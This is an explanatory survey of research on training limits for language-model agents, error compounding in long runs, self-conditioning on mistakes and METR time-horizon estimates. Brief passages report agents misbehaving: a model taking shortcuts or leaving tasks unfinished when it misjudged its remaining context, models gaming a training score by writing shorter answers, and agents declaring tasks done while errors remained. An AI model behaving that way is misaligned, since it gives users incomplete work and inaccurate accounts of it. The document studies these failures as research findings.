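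The human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles is about 270 deaths per billion hours at 25 miles per hour, so the standard for cars is much easier to test than the one for aircraft. A taxi fleet can therefore come close to meeting it with road miles alone. If regulators instead required a car a hundred times safer than human drivers, the fleet would have to drive 27.5 billion miles without a death, by the rule of three. At Waymo's current pace, that would take about 135 years, and the software would have to stay the same throughout.

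## Episode limits in the training of language-model agents

Reinforcement learning for language models also limits the length of episodes. The limit may be in tokens for a written answer, or in turns or hours for an agent that uses tools. The limit in training often differs from the one in use. For instance, *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained agents with a limit of 5 turns for answering questions with a search engine and 30 for household tasks in a text simulation, then tested all of them with a limit of 20 turns.

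A language model can lose more of its reward to a cutoff than the walking robot does. The robot earns a reward at every step, so it loses only the rewards that would have come after the cutoff. A model working on a mathematics problem usually earns its entire reward for the final answer, so it gets nothing if it reaches the limit before answering.

### Sound reasoning that runs out of room

*DAPO* (2025) describes a system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University that trains models on competition mathematics. A correct answer earned 1 point and any other answer −1. By default, answers that hit the length limit counted as wrong. The underlying algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), samples a group of answers to the same question and compares them:

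advantage = (reward − group's average reward)/(standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose 8 of 16 answers are correct, 5 are wrong and 3 are cut off. The average reward is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so the unfinished answers get an advantage of −1, the same as the wrong ones. Even if an unfinished answer was a few lines from the right result, training makes every step in it less likely.

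The simplest correction is masking, which leaves cut-off answers out of the update. Masking raised a 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, from 30% to 36%. An unrelated change then raised it to 38%, a soft penalty for length to 41%, and two more changes to 50%. The changes were added one after another, so the gain from each might have been different in another order.

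The soft penalty is zero up to 16,384 tokens and then grows steadily to −1 at 20,480, where generation stops. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens therefore earns 0.5 points instead of 1. Near the limit, the penalty restores some of the pressure to finish in time that masking removes, but a long correct answer still earns more than a wrong one.

*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) comes to a different conclusion about masking. It writes the score in training as a product:

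training score = share of answers that finish × accuracy of those that finish

A model can raise this score by reasoning better or just by writing less, because answers cut off by the token limit count as wrong. In the report's first training stage, a limit of about 8,000 tokens initially cut off some 40% of the answers. If 60% of the finished answers were correct, the score would be 36%. Shortening the answers until only 10% were cut off would raise the score to 45%, even if accuracy among the finished answers dropped to 50%. In the actual training, the overall score similarly rose for the first 100 steps while the accuracy of finished answers fell sharply.

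Leaving the cut-off answers out of training entirely, known as masking, had the opposite effect. Finished answers became more accurate, but more and more answers ran past the limit and the overall score fell. Only finished answers could be penalized for being wrong, so the model could avoid the penalty by running past the limit. With about 32,000 tokens at test time, enough for most answers to finish, models trained with and without masking were equally accurate. Training without masking also shortened the average answer from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400, and answers grew longer again when a later stage raised the limit. The project therefore did not use masking.

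On Countdown, a puzzle solved by writing an equation that reaches a target number, *VL Norm* (2025) found that neither masking nor the soft penalty helped. Masking led to the longest answers and the penalty to the shortest, which limited how much the model explored.

The starting models may explain part of the disagreement. *DAPO* began with a base model that had not yet learned to reason at length, while the Skywork project began with one that already wrote very long answers, many of which it could apparently shorten without losing accuracy. The right way to score answers that exceed the limit also depends on whether the same limit will apply in use. If users will get only 8,000 tokens, an answer that needs 12,000 will fail, so it is correct to score it as wrong in training.

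An episode limit that exists only in training distorts the training objective most on hard tasks. *ReAPO* (2026) studies models that retry a problem until they succeed, and shows that the error from allowing only K attempts shrinks exponentially as K grows. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability q, and training tries to minimise the expected number of failures, a limit of K attempts leaves out a share (1 − q)^K of the expected failures. With 50 attempts, this share is 0.5% for a problem that the model solves one time in ten, but 61% for one it solves one time in a hundred.

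### Using a value estimate at the cutoff

Bootstrapping, the correction that worked for the hopping robot, would credit an unfinished answer with its estimated future reward. GRPO can't do this because it has no value function. It compares each answer's reward only with the average reward of complete runs, which doesn't show how promising a half-finished answer is. Leaving out the value function avoids training a second model, but developers then have to either penalise unfinished answers or ignore them.

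*Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025), also from ByteDance, keeps a value function. If the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, the value of a partial answer is the estimated chance that it will end up correct. If this estimate rises from 0.4 to 0.7 over the stretch of text before a cutoff, bootstrapping gives that stretch positive credit, masking ignores it, and the default rule penalizes it.

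The method generates answers of up to 24,000 tokens in rounds of up to 8,000. After each round, it updates the policy on the new tokens, and unfinished answers continue in the next round. At the cutoff, it assumes that one more token would not change the value. The influence of later estimates fades by 5% per token, so 60 tokens before the cutoff, the missing text has less than 5% of its full weight. Training can also skip the last few tokens, where the estimate is noisiest. The value function learns only from the actual rewards of finished answers, so it is not trained on its own errors.

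The resulting model scored 62% on AIME 2024, and training took 60% less time than a comparable run with ordinary PPO, mostly because it didn't wait for the longest answers. The method still has a final limit, so an answer that needs 30,000 tokens gets no reward, and the value function learns to predict failure for it.

### Agents that stop too early

An agent can also learn when to stop from a limit that exists only in training. Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reasoning Cache* that training rewards only runs that finish within the limit, so models tend to stop near that length even when they are allowed to run longer.

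Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking vs. Doing*, tested this mismatch directly by training web-browsing agents with limits of 5, 10 or 20 steps and testing them with a limit of 30. The tasks came from WebArena, a set of simulated websites including a shop, a forum and a content management system, and most needed around 6 steps. The agent trained with the 5-step limit learned quickly, then got worse with further training, and in tests it often stopped early with plenty of steps left.

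Training kept only the successful runs and taught the agent to imitate them. With a limit of 5 steps, the agent saw many examples of stopping soon and none of continuing past 5 steps. Cut-off runs were not penalized, so a penalty cannot have caused the problem, and masking would not have prevented it.

The agent trained with a 20-step limit took more steps in tests, but it learned slowly. A successful 20-step run can include pointless steps, and imitating the run reinforces those too. At first the agent learned to favour going back or trying random links. The longer limit eventually helped on the content management system, which requires exploration, but made little difference on the forum.

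Prompting can undo some early stopping. When Shen and colleagues asked an untrained agent to check its work each time it declared a task finished, it changed its action about a quarter of the time, and its success rate rose from about 23% to at least 28%. When asked too often, the agent sometimes replaced correct answers with wrong ones.

### Raising the limit in stages

Shen and colleagues' remedy was to start with a limit of 10 steps and raise it to 20 and then 30. On WebVoyager, a benchmark of 427 tasks on real websites, this worked better than either fixed limit:

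| Training | WebVoyager | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8% | 18.3% |
| 10 steps throughout | 59.1% | 23.8% |
| 30 steps throughout | 45.2% | 19.0% |
| 10, 20, then 30 steps | 64.8% | 26.1% |

The agent trained with 30 steps from the start did worse on WebVoyager than an untrained one, because it drifted into aimless exploration. With the staged limit, runs became shorter at first, then longer as the limit rose. Going back and starting new searches also became more common, which wasn't always useful. On Amazon tasks the staged agent succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 74% for the agent trained with 10 steps, and on GitHub tasks it sometimes searched the web when the site's own filters would have worked better.

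Three other studies raised the limit during training. *AgentGym-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained agents for web search, games and simulated science experiments. *KLong* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent to reproduce the code behind machine-learning papers. *Long-MDR* (Tai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained research agents that work with images as well as text.

| Study | Limit in training | Length in tests | Result |
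|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues | raised in stages, in turns | several limits; more turns helped | 2 to 6.5 points better than without stages, in five environments |
| Liu and colleagues | 2, 4, then 6 hours | 8.9 hours on average before this training | score rose from 55.9 to 57.3, 58.7 and 62.6 |
| Tai and colleagues | 25, 50, then 75 turns | 50 or 75 turns | 35.7% with 50 turns, 42.3% with 75 |

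Only the first of these compares staged and fixed limits cleanly. In the web-search environment, agents allowed 10 turns from the start improved fastest but then collapsed, while those limited to 5 turns improved steadily and levelled off. The staged agents improved more slowly at first than the 10-turn agents but performed best by the end.

Liu and colleagues had a practical reason to train in stages, since a full attempt takes about 12 hours. Scores rose steadily from stage to stage, but each stage also added more training, so the longer limit may not explain all of the improvement. Their timeouts are also less harmful than a token limit in mathematics, because a judge model grades whatever code exists against a detailed checklist, and an unfinished attempt can still earn part of the reward. To prevent early stopping, Liu and colleagues disabled the command that ends the task during the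 early part of each run.

Tai and colleagues trained one agent with a limit of 75 turns throughout. At first it did about as well as an agent limited to 25 turns, and then it got worse. The limit may have had little to do with this decline, because the 75-turn agent also kept learning from a stronger teacher model the whole time, and an agent that started with 25 turns declined too when the teacher's guidance continued for longer. The two scores in the table are also not directly comparable, because the lower one comes from a formal evaluation that blocked access to public answer pages and the higher one comes from checks during training.

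When the reward comes only at the end of a task, an agent that starts with short tasks earns rewards more often. Suppose a task has ten steps and an untrained agent gets each right half the time. It completes all ten in about one attempt in a thousand, so nearly every full-length run ends without a reward. If training on single steps first raises the success rate to 95% per step, about 60% of ten-step attempts succeed. *h1* (2025) proves a result of this kind, in which training on gradually longer problems needs exponentially fewer samples than training at full length from the start. In its experiments, models trained on chains of simple school mathematics problems became up to about twice as accurate on harder benchmarks.

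Weak agents also tend to fill a long run with useless actions. *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning* (2025) cuts a run off once the agent stops making progress, for example when a new query closely resembles an earlier one. This worked better than ordinary GRPO, so a well-placed cutoff can help training.

When the starting model is already competent, raising the token limit in stages may shorten training without improving accuracy. In the Skywork project, training with a limit of 8,000 tokens and then 16,000 reached about 60% accuracy on AIME 2024, the same as training with 16,000 throughout. The staged run took about 100 fewer hours over 1,000 steps.

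### Reasoning past the training limit

Even the longest training limit will be too short for some tasks. In *e3*, Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested several open reasoning models with up to 32,000 tokens, roughly one and a half to two times their training limits. Raising the number of tokens allowed in testing from 16,000 to 32,000 hardly improved the models' results on AIME 2025. The researchers then trained a small 1.7-billion-parameter model on up to 16,000 tokens, and its accuracy kept rising up to 32,000.

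They attribute the difference to whether the model can check its own work. If each attempt fails independently with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is p^k. With p = 0.8, this is 33% for 5 attempts and 11% for 10, so a model that always recognises a correct result benefits from a longer run even if its attempts get no better. A model that can't recognise a correct result gains little from further attempts.

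Results on two tasks support this explanation. In Countdown, where an equation is easy to check, models trained with 500 to 1,000 tokens kept improving at 8 to 16 times that length. In multiplication of long numbers, which the model was bad at checking, running it for 16 times the training length raised accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. After Setlur and colleagues taught the model to check its multiplications, longer runs improved its results on this task too.

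Learning from wrong answers also helped. When training makes a short failed answer less likely, some of that probability can shift to longer answers that include another check. Without updates from failed answers, the model tried fewer different solutions and repeated itself more often. On hard problems, a very short limit can cancel this benefit by forcing the model to answer too soon. Setlur and colleagues therefore recommend matching the limit to the difficulty of the problems, by choosing the shortest limit at which most answers finish and longer answers would still do better.

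Wu and colleagues went much further by dividing a long run into short ones. Their model reasons up to a limit, writes a summary of one or two paragraphs, discards the rest and starts again from the summary, so no single stretch is longer than those in training. A model with 4 billion parameters that was allowed 16,000 tokens in training solved 40% of the problems from a November 2025 mathematics competition when allowed 16,000 tokens in the test, and nearly 70% when allowed 512,000.

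The summaries work partly like the resets that kept the walking robot in familiar poses. Some training episodes also start from stored summaries, so the model learns to continue from a later point without generating the whole run each time. This resembles the remedy for recurrent models that starts training from the final memory of an earlier passage.

### Telling an agent how much room is left

An agent that has an accurate estimate of its remaining time or space can pace itself, as the driver did in the queue of cars. If the estimate is wrong, the agent can rush for no reason, much as the hopping robot dived at a deadline that existed only in training.

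In September 2025, Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it estimated that it was near the end of its context window, even with plenty of room left. The model's estimates of the remaining space were precise but too low. Reminders at the start of the prompt were not enough to prevent the shortcuts, so Cognition repeated them at the end. The model stopped rushing when Cognition gave it a million-token window but used no more than 200,000 tokens. Cognition did not establish whether limits in training had caused the behaviour.

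When the limit is real, accurate information about it can help an agent. *Budget-Aware Tool-Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) found that web-search agents gained little from a larger allowance of tool calls alone, but used it better when a small add-on kept showing them how many calls remained.

The number shown to the agent has to describe the limit that ends the task. If the harness summarises a full context and lets the agent continue, the space left in the context is not a deadline. An agent that sees only that number may rush a job it has hours left to finish.

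## How a language-model agent's mistakes affect its later steps

A longer limit helps an agent only if it gets most of the extra steps right or can repair the ones it gets wrong. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in 2023 that language models are bound to fail at this, because they write one token after another and each token depends on those before it. In slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) gives the argument as a formula. If every token has a probability e of leaving the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

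(1 − e)ⁿ

LeCun argues that the probability that a language model's answer is correct shrinks towards zero as the answer gets longer, and he considers the problem unfixable without a major redesign. He was still making this argument in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

### What the formula assumes

The same calculation applies to an agent's steps. If each step succeeds with probability p and the agent never repairs a mistake, all t steps succeed with probability p^t. The length that the agent completes half the time is

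ln 0.5 / ln p

which is 69 steps at p = 99% and 693 steps at 99.9%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, draw a more hopeful conclusion from this formula: task length can keep growing quickly while scores on single steps barely rise. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% makes the feasible task ten times as long. Starting from 99%, an agent needs 99.5% to double the length and 99.75% to double it again.

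Small differences in an agent's success rate on each segment of a task compound over many segments. In the command-line benchmark in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed an average of 88% of the segments it reached and GLM-5.3-Flash passed 74%. They passed six segments in a row in 47% and 16% of runs. Raising each average to the sixth power gives roughly these figures, but the averages come from the same runs, so the match is automatic and doesn't show that every segment was equally risky.

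The formula assumes that the chance of a mistake is the same at every step, whatever happened earlier, and that no mistake can be repaired. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and treats whether the assumptions hold as an empirical question.

An agent that can recover from its mistakes stays on track for much more of a long run than one that can't. Suppose an agent that is on track goes wrong with probability e at each step, and one that is off track gets back with probability r. Over a long run, it is on track for a fraction r/(e + r) of its steps. If e is 1% and r is 20%, that fraction stays at about 95% however long the run continues. *Contra LeCun on Autoregressive LLMs are doomed* objects to LeCun's argument on similar grounds, saying that a model that reasons in writing can arrive at a wrong estimate, notice the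 problem and correct it.

Some newer theory still rules out recovery from mistakes. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) assumes that adding tokens never brings a wrong text closer to the right one. That is reasonable if the output has to match a reference text, but less so for an agent that can go back and edit a file.

The risk may also vary from token to token. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that most errors occur at a few key tokens, on which the rest of the text depends. If a 1,000-token answer has 20 key tokens with a 1% error rate, and the other tokens have a 0.001% error rate, the answer will be correct 81% of the time. At the same error rates, a 10,000-token answer would be correct only 12% of the time if it had 200 key tokens, but 67% of the time if it had 30. The argument therefore depends on key tokens becoming sparser in longer texts, which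 may not happen when an agent faces a new decision at every turn.

Both objections make long runs look safer than p^t suggests. The formula is too optimistic, however, if one mistake makes the next more likely.

### A long task made of easy steps

Sinha and colleagues tested for this effect with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a list of 100 common words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn it gets one of the words, adds that word's number to a running total and reports the new total. The main experiment used Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

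All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first step, yet within 15 turns even the best model had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Larger models stayed accurate for much longer than smaller ones, although the task needed no knowledge that the smaller ones lacked. The models could easily look up numbers or add two numbers, but they had trouble doing both while keeping track of a total.

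*Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) warns that a declining success curve is evidence of how an agent will perform in use, not of why it fails. The share of perfect runs would fall even with a constant error rate, so Sinha and colleagues also measured the accuracy of each turn. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. With a constant error rate, this accuracy would have stayed level, but it fell as the run went on.

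There were two likely reasons. The model might be worse at using a long text, whatever it contains, or its earlier mistakes might lead it to make more, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. To tell these apart, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, set the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

Even with an entirely correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone did some harm. At the same length, accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they still got worse when it contained errors.

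Sinha and colleagues suggest that this comes from training models to predict likely text. After a page of wrong sums, another wrong sum is a plausible continuation, and larger models are better at picking up such patterns. If that is right, the comparison with the walking robot is imperfect. The robot falls because its mistake has put it in a pose it did not encounter in training, whereas a language model may have been trained on plenty of text full of errors and may be predicting quite accurately how such text continues.

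### Why thinking models resisted

The effect disappeared in Qwen3's "thinking" models, which were trained with reinforcement learning to reason in writing before they answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every answer in the history was wrong.

One possible reason is that reinforcement learning rewards success at the task instead of a likely continuation of the text. Another is that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model thinks about each turn more independently. Written reasoning alone is not enough, since Gemma 3 models that reasoned only because the prompt told them to were still affected by their earlier mistakes.

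Models without this training could continue for longer when Sinha and colleagues kept only the most recent turns in the history. Dropping the earlier turns is safe in this task because the latest total contains everything the model needs, but an agent on a real task might lose an instruction. Asking models to recheck their totals at each turn helped Gemma 3 at first but used up the available context sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

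Thinking models could also do far more in one turn. Given a long list of words at once, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers and be right at least 80% of the time. At the same accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 could add up 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. These scores are from 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since. By the p^t formula, GPT-5's result implies at most about one unrepaired mistake in 10,000 steps.

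Sinha and colleagues caution that good performance on the running sum is necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks, and that their results, which describe the models of the time, could change with further training. Their measure of success on the whole task gives no credit for correcting a mistake.

To see whether self-conditioning matters in more realistic tasks, the researchers read annotated records of failed agent runs and looked for agents that kept repeating an earlier mistake. They estimate that this happened in about 48% of failures in ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulation), 33% in WebShop (online shopping) and 20% in GAIA (questions for a general assistant). They acknowledge that judging individual steps in such tasks is subjective. An agent that doesn't know how to do something will also fail at it repeatedly, whatever its history contains, so self-conditioning may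 account for a smaller share of failures.

### Later tests with planted mistakes

*Pigeonholing* (2026) found the same weakness in question answering. When the conversation contained wrong answers, models' performance fell by 10% to 62%, averaged across subject areas, and more wrong answers lowered it further. The models often repeated the exact wrong answer they had seen. They also became more confident after seeing an answer, whether or not it was right.

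A mistake can make everything after it wrong without causing any new mistakes. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) shows this with a 400-step bookkeeping task. At each step the model, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 with thinking turned off, receives a record, reports how many records it has seen so far, adds two numbers, and says whether the record's code has appeared before. In 20 undisturbed runs, the count was never wrong.

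Serval then changed one of the model's past answers, around step 100, so that its count was ten too high. In all 20 runs the model continued from the wrong number and was still ten too high after 20 more steps. Each of those later steps would be correct by Sinha and colleagues' per-turn measure, because the model kept adding one. Deleting old turns would not have helped, because the wrong number was in the latest line. When Serval put the last valid count before every message, the model returned to the right number within two steps in every run.

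The reminder also worked when a block of irrelevant text came before every message. With this text added, the count went wrong in 15 of 20 runs without the reminder and in none with it. A single reminder after the first error was much less reliable. It restored the count for at least five steps in 8 of 15 runs, but the count later went wrong again in 4 of those. All of these reminders came from a program with access to the true count, and an agent in use would need an equally reliable source for it.

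In the same task, the error rate for spotting repeated codes also rose late in the run, even when only steps with no earlier mistakes of any kind were counted. It went from about 0.1% before step 200 (3 errors) to 1.3% after it (5 errors). These counts are small, but they suggest that self-conditioning was not the only cause. Codes that had last appeared 150 or 300 steps earlier could only come up late in the run, and the growing number of codes to remember seems to have led to more false alarms.

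Agents repair some of their mistakes. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) planted errors in models' written reasoning and found that the models often still reached the right answer. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined agents that had already recovered from one error and found that they recovered from 56.8% of later ones. They recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type as the first and 47.5% of those of a different type. The agents may have learned from the first recovery, but some types of error are probably easier to fix, and an agent that fixes one such error is likely to fix another.

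Very small models can have the opposite problem and repeat a tool call they have just seen fail, as *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) describes. Clearing the history removes the failed call that prompts the repetition, but it also removes the error message that explains what went wrong. The paper instead tries blocking the exact text of the failed call, so that the model can't write it again.

### Training on the model's own mistakes

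A language model first learns to predict each word of a text from the correct words before it. In use, it continues from words it wrote itself. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, and *Interactive Natural Language Processing* (2023) treats it as the same problem as in behaviour cloning.

Samy Bengio and colleagues proposed an early remedy, scheduled sampling, in 2015, and used it in their winning entry to an image-captioning contest that year. During training, the method sometimes replaces the correct previous word with the model's own prediction, and more often as training goes on. But the next target word still comes from the original text. If that text is "the train leaves at noon" and the model has written "the train at", the next target is still "at", so training encourages "the train at at". DAgger avoids this because the expert sees what the learner did before giving the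 correct next action.

Another 2015 proposal, by Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and colleagues, was to train language models with reinforcement learning so that they learn to correct mistakes in their own output. Sinha and colleagues see the same idea behind more recent reinforcement learning for self-correction. The idea also fits their finding that thinking models resist self-conditioning.

On-policy distillation brings language models closer to DAgger. In ordinary distillation, a student model copies runs by a stronger teacher. Here the student does the task itself and the teacher assesses each token it writes, as *TurnOPD* (2026) explains. A common training objective is to reduce the average, over the student's tokens, of

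log(student's probability / teacher's probability)

If the student had a 60% chance of making a certain tool call and the teacher would have had a 5% chance, the term is log 12, or about 2.5, and training makes the call less likely. The teacher can score every token this way, so labels don't have to come from a human expert.

However, the teacher's advice may become less useful late in a run. *TCOD* (2026) reports that the teacher gives lower and lower probabilities to the student's tokens as the turns go by, and attributes this to accumulated errors that take the student into situations the teacher can't handle reliably. *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (2026) found the same pattern, and longer training did not lessen it. The low probabilities don't prove that the advice is bad, since a good teacher should also give a low probability to a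 bad action. But the teacher, like the expert in DAgger, helps only if it can recover from the learner's mistakes.

The proposed solutions keep the student near situations the teacher can handle. *TCOD* starts training on short runs and gradually lengthens them. The curriculum method has the teacher take some turns early in training and the student take all of them later. *SAGE-OPD* (2026) instead selects the turns at which to apply the teacher's guidance and how much weight to give it.

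In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025), the student model starts the task, and at a randomly chosen step the expert model takes full control and continues to the end. Before the switch, the software rewrites the history in the expert's format. These runs show how an expert continues from the situation the student created, much like operator takeovers in robot training. Because the switch comes at a random step, they include situations from different stages of a task.

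Such training does not necessarily help most on long tasks. *SERO* (2026) extended an existing reinforcement-learning method with training on continuations from an oracle and tested it on ALFWorld. In familiar settings, success rose from 90.4% to 98.7% on the shortest tasks but stayed at about 90% on the longest. In new settings, success on the longest tasks rose from 83.5% to 87.3%, but the original score had a spread of about 6 points, so the gain may be chance. If the training worked mainly by stopping errors from compounding, we would expect larger gains on long tasks than on short ones, although even the "long" tasks here needed only seven steps or a few more.

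Artificial mistakes have been a poor substitute for a language model's own mistakes in training. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) trained models to correct errors that researchers had inserted into multiplication and Sudoku problems. The models did not learn to correct themselves, even though the inserted errors covered the plausible kinds of mistake. Random disturbances worked much better for the simulated half-cheetah and humanoid, probably in part because a robot can correct its posture without detecting a mistake.

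### Checking, undoing and actions that are final

An agent working on a computer has ways to recover from mistakes that a robot lacks. If it breaks a program, it can run the tests, see which ones fail and restore the previous version of the file. A robot that drops a cup can't restore the earlier state in this way. The agent can also reread its original instructions at step 500. In the linear bound for DAgger, a single mistake then adds only the loss from the few steps needed to repair it.

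An agent has to find a mistake before it can correct it. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that self-correction doesn't reliably improve reasoning unless the model gets outside information, such as a test result. Rereading the history of a run often isn't enough to find the mistake. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), six leading models tried to identify the step where a run went wrong. The best accuracy was 63.2% on short scientific tasks and 26.8% on long software tasks.

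*LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) checks an agent's work directly in the environment. A manager model assigns one small subtask at a time to an executor, which starts with an empty history. An auditor with read-only access then inspects the files or the screen, and only what it confirms goes into the record for the next round. With Qwen 3.7-Plus, this design raised the success rate from 51.8% to 80.7% on WeaveBench, a set of computer tasks, and from 69.7% to 77.2% on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. The design changes several things at once, including the amount of computation, so these results don't show how much the checking contributed.

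Self-conditioning might suggest simply deleting mistakes from an agent's history. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, show why that can backfire. They stopped agents that had just entered a wrong value in a plan, edited the history, and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue. The wrong value itself stayed in the plan in every case. They then counted how many of the next few entries still to be filled or corrected ended up right:

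| Change to the history | Entries that ended up right |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| A neutral note | 51% |
| A note pointing out the mistake and giving the right value | 66% |
| The agent appears to have entered the right value | 44% |

The last two histories both contain the right answer, but the one that hides the mistake led to worse results than no edit. A model that treats an entry as finished is unlikely to return to it. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of honesty, because the helpful note also came as a message from the user, and some models catch errors more readily when the errors appear to be someone else's.

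Misleading histories also arise without anyone editing them. Pakhomov and colleagues took their cases from 1,350 runs, in which agents declared the task done 1,074 times. In 393 of these, the plan still contained a wrong value that the software had confirmed as saved.

False reports of failure also cause harm. In AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, Pakhomov and colleagues replaced the confirmation of a successful database change with an error message. The success rate on the whole task fell from 49% to 38%. When the change had added a new entry, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51% of runs, compared with 4% when it saw the true confirmation. Trying again was sensible given an error message that no data had changed, but if the entry had been a payment, the customer would have paid twice.

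A few irreversible actions can matter more than all the others in a run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that took 98 actions in 22 minutes. Only two had outside effects. One renamed an account, and the other sent a message to the wrong person. LeCun's assumption that nothing can be repaired is realistic for the message, but not for most of the other steps. If every action were irreversible and 99% reliable, the whole run would succeed 37% of the time. With only two irreversible actions, the figure would be 98%, provided the agent corrected its other mistakes, such as looking up the wrong address, before it acted on them.

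## Whether the risk of failure rises or falls during an agent's run

An agent that has worked for an hour without failing may be less likely, equally likely or more likely to fail in the next hour. Suppose it completes one-hour tasks half of the time and now has a two-hour job. If the job is split into two fresh one-hour runs that must both succeed, the chance of success is 25%. One continuous run has the same chance if the hazard rate (the risk of failing at a given moment, having not failed so far) is constant. If the hazard rate grows in proportion to the time already spent, the continuous run's chance drops to 6%, and splitting the job is much better. If the hazard rate falls as quickly as some analysts have inferred from test results, the continuous run's chance is 35%, and splitting the job makes success less likely.

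The experiments with planted mistakes are relevant to this question, but most used artificial tasks such as running sums. The dispute over more realistic work has centred on data from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed describing an agent by its 50% time horizon. This is the time that people typically need for tasks the agent completes half of the time. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For 29% of the tasks it had too few valid attempts and used an expert's figure, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. The agent then attempts each task several times, a program scores the results, and METR fits a curve:

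chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and h is the horizon, the value of t at which the chance of success is one half. The slope β determines how sharply that chance drops as tasks get longer.

The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the agent can keep running. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because many people could do them in parallel.

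METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the time horizon for recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, is now about a human working week and doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In May, METR warned that its tasks could not support reliable estimates above 16 hours. The update adds much longer tasks and some that require judgment, on which models did worse. Models also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

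The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, included the uncertainty in how long tasks take humans in the calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people's times would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

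### A constant hazard and a half-life

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) suggests a simpler curve. It assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. The agent's 50% horizon is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive isotope, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success.

This is the p^t formula again, with minutes of human time in place of steps. The length that an agent completes with probability q is

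horizon at q = 50% horizon × ln q / ln 0.5

If the risk of failure is constant, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be 0.32 times the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Ord's constant-risk curve fitted about as well overall as METR's, with one adjustable number instead of two. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any subtask fails the whole task, and that agents were not good at recovering.

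People's success rates fell more slowly than a constant hazard would predict. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which would imply about 6% at 12 hours, but their success rate at that length was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at repairing earlier mistakes. The human curve also combined people of different ability, which could produce the same slower decline without any repair.

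### A falling hazard

In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool in survival analysis that lets the hazard change over time:

chance of success = e^(−(t/s)^k)

The number s sets the time scale, and k, the shape parameter, determines how the hazard changes over time. The hazard is constant if k is 1. It falls if k is below 1, as it does for newborn animals that survive their first weeks, and rises if k is above 1, as it does for parts that wear out. Hamilton estimated k at 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people, and concluded that agents become less likely to fail as they go on.

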